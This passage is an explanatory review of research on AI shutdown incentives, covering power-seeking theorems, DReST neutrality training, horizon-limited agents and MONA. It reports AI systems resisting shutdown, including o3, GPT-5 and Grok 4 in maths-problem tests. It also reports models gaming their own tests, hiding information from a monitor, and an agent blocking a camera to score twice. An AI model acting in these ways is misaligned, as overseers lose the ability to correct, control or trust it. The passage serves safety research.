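Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reassignments of them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half of the possible reassignments of these values favour robbery. If blackmail and murder are also options, three quarters of the reassignments favour a crime, but this person is no more likely to commit one.

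Thorstad's second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a capable agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states does not reliably predict what the agent will do, and this is also true in the original shutdown example.

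Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking control of humanity. An agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales counts as seeking power under the theorems' definition.

The first two objections are convincing against using the theorems to predict how a particular agent will behave. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't pick rewards at random, but add that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid the problem. The break-even calculation, however, assumes only a single agent that expects positive rewards if it continues and nothing if it stops, so it doesn't depend on counting reward functions.

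Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to agents that have learned their goals from training. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown and γ is high enough, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these recurring states makes shutdown a worse choice. The more recurring states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

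Turning this share into a probability requires assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible, because networks generalise from what they have learned. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

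### Training an agent to be neutral about episode length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown through training. They wanted agents that care what happens within an episode of a given length but have no preference between episode lengths. They count an agent as preferring X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

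Their main experiment uses a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. An episode ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button, which extends it to eight. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. With γ = 0.95, an agent that only maximises the value of its coins therefore learns to step on the button.

The alternative reward is called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row, and nothing it observes tells it which episode it is in. In episode i, a coin of value c earns

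λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier episodes in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the largest discounted coin total available at this length. The constant λ is 0.9. The term (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up so far if the agent had chosen them equally often.

Suppose the first two episodes were both long. A third long episode has an exponent of 2 − 1 = 1, which multiplies its coins by 0.9. A short one has an exponent of 0 − 1 = −1, which multiplies its coins by 1.11. λ is a discount factor like γ, but it discounts repetition instead of delay. Dividing by m makes the best short episode and the best long one equally valuable, so the bigger coin is no longer a reason to press the button.

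An agent that always chose the long episode and collected everything available would earn 18.8 in total over the series. Choosing each length half the time earns an average of 66.9. An agent that could count the episodes could do better still with a fixed plan, such as 32 long episodes followed by 32 short ones, which would earn about 102. The agent therefore must not know which episode it is in. Thornley and colleagues prove that, without this knowledge, any policy that maximises the expected return chooses all lengths equally often and collects as much as possible at each.

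They use two measures:

- Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" depends on the episode length it chose. The maximum is 1.
- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits. With two lengths it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

After 131,072 episodes, agents trained with the ordinary reward had an average neutrality of 0.199, equivalent to choosing the same length about 97% of the time. Agents trained with DReST averaged 0.9945, equivalent to a split of about 54 to 46. Usefulness was 0.936 for the ordinary agents and 0.900 for the DReST agents, and both took about as long to learn to collect coins.

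In a real task, we may not know the best possible result at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tested DReST without dividing by m. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 while the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so the agent still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be good enough.

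### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing randomly between long and short episodes would not lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time, because outside the grid an agent can usually change only the probability of each length, and must give something up to do so. Making that sacrifice would be like deciding to flip a coin and then spending money to bias it.

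Suppose an agent scores 10 in a short run and 20 in a long one. If it accepts its operator's control, the run is short with probability 0.9. If it resists, it always loses 1 point, but the run is long with probability 0.9.

| | Score if short | Score if long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Resist | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An agent that maximises its expected score resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with accepting at each of the two possible episode lengths, and accepts because accepting is better at both. It behaves as if it couldn't affect when shutdown happens.

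This argument relies on further assumptions, including that resisting always has some cost. Thornley and colleagues describe it as somewhat speculative.

### Larger networks and language models

The first experiments stored a separate policy for every situation in a single small grid, so they couldn't show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others. In a later version, posted on the forum LessWrong under the same title, they also trained two language models with 8 billion parameters. Each training question offered one good and one bad option for each run length, short and long.

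| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small grid (2024) | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3 8B, new questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new questions | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

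For the language models, "ordinary" means the model before DReST training. On the new grids, the DReST agents also collected a larger share of the available coins than the ordinary agents, which had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues therefore suspect that choosing at random reduced overfitting.

In a more important test, the language models answered a kind of question that training had not included. The questions described situations like the one with scores of 10 and 20, where influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length. DReST training reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. For both models, the share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the most likely answer fell from more than half to almost none. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama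 model, DReST training cut the share of cases in which the model chose to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

If training had only made the answers more random, the probabilities should have moved towards 0.5, but Qwen's moved past it and Llama's moved further away. Qwen also still favoured influencing shutdown when this improved the score at each length. Llama became less likely to do so even then, so it may partly have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

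These results are encouraging, but the models were answering multiple-choice questions about scores and had no hours of their own work to lose. A probability of 0.23 or 0.30 would also be far too high in a system that could prevent its own shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's main criticism of DReST is that longer runs are often more valuable. If a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000, an agent that always presses the button collects 1,000. A neutral agent collects 500.5 on average but still gets the maximum usefulness score of 1, because the measure compares it only with agents that ran for the same length of time. Thorstad notes that there is no limit to how many coins a neutral agent can miss out on this way.

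If an agent can choose between two episode lengths and picks the long one half the time, it collects at least half as much reward as an agent that always picks the long one. With ten lengths, an agent that picks each equally often might collect only a tenth as much.

Cullen and colleagues chose their measure of usefulness knowing this. Scoring agents on total coins would reward a preference for longer runs, the preference they want to remove. They expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense when the agents can't easily control how long they run, but they haven't tested this yet.

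### Limiting the horizon to one episode

Another approach lets the agent prefer more reward to less but limits how far ahead it looks. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose an agent that maximises reward only within the current episode. It works inside a box meant to keep it from affecting the outside world until the episode ends, so any power it gained outside would come too late to increase its reward.

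The box and the horizon depend on each other. Without the box, the agent might gain from influencing the outside world before the episode ended. Without the limited horizon, it might use one episode to prepare for the next.

The discount weight on each reward is 1 until the episode ends and 0 afterwards. Each weight is tied to a fixed time step, so the agent has no reason to change its plans as time passes. With m steps left and a reward of 1 per step, the agent would give up as much as m in reward to prevent an early shutdown, but nothing to prevent one after the episode. Shorter episodes reduce the incentive to prevent shutdown but also rule out longer tasks. Thornley and colleagues raise the same problem for agents that stop caring after a set time, since there may be no duration that is both long enough to be useful and short enough to be safe.

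### MONA: one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go further and train with γ = 0. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An agent trained this way would normally ignore all the later effects of its actions, so an overseer adds a second reward for actions that seem likely to help later. At each step, training maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

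where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action in advance, without seeing how it turned out.

If A equalled γ times the expected value of the next state, this would be the expression that the Bellman equation maximises, and MONA would choose the same actions as ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA therefore differs in taking its estimate of the future from the overseer's judgement, whereas ordinary training learns it from what happened later, including rewards that the agent got by cheating.

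With γ = 0, the agent gives no weight to the rewards it would collect by preventing shutdown. But it again has an incentive to prevent shutdown if the overseer approves of actions that keep it running. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

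They tested MONA in three settings where an agent can cheat by preparing in one step and benefiting in another:

- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass.
- A language model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan. Nationality helps predict the correct answer in this task. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its summary in a form that a monitor didn't notice.
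- An agent in a grid gets a reward for moving a block to a target, and a camera is supposed to make sure it scores only once. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera's view and score twice.

MONA prevented the cheating in all three. In the programming task, the model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward than the ordinary one, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Noisy approval could still work well, but when the approval depended on what happened after the action, cheating over several steps could return even with γ = 0.

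The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They developed it for future systems whose plans people might be unable to check.

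MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply. Longer steps leave more room for this.

### The training discount and the trained model

As with OpenAI Five, γ in these methods is a setting of the training algorithm. It affects which behaviour training reinforces, but the trained model doesn't necessarily weigh the future by γ, or calculate a discounted sum at all.

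Farquhar and colleagues point out that even training to predict one token at a time produces language models that write coherent paragraphs. They say that MONA removes training's incentive to cheat over several steps but doesn't guarantee that the model won't cheat this way. For example, the model might have picked up long-term aims from other parts of its training.

Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on the learning algorithm. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Leike and colleagues used two algorithms to train agents on the same grid with an off switch. Agents trained with Rainbow, which learns the values of actions, allowed shutdown, while agents trained with A2C learned to resist it.

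Recent tests of language models are also hard to explain with a fixed γ. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. After an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that still clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

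The instruction didn't change how any of these models had been trained. If o3 and GPT-5 had been weighing the downsides of resisting against a discounted stream of future rewards, it is not obvious why one sentence would have made so much difference. They were probably trying to finish the task, and stopped resisting once it was clear that the user also wanted them to allow the shutdown.

A single choice is weak evidence of a model's discount factor. If a model takes 100 now over 110 one step later, any γ below about 0.909 would explain it, and so would a habit of taking the first reward on offer. A better test would vary how much reward the model must give up to avoid shutdown. In the example at the start of this section, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up 8 but not 10, and one with γ = 0.99 would give up 98 but not 100. If the most a model would give up changed with the wording of the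 question while the rewards stayed the same, no single γ would describe how it values the future.
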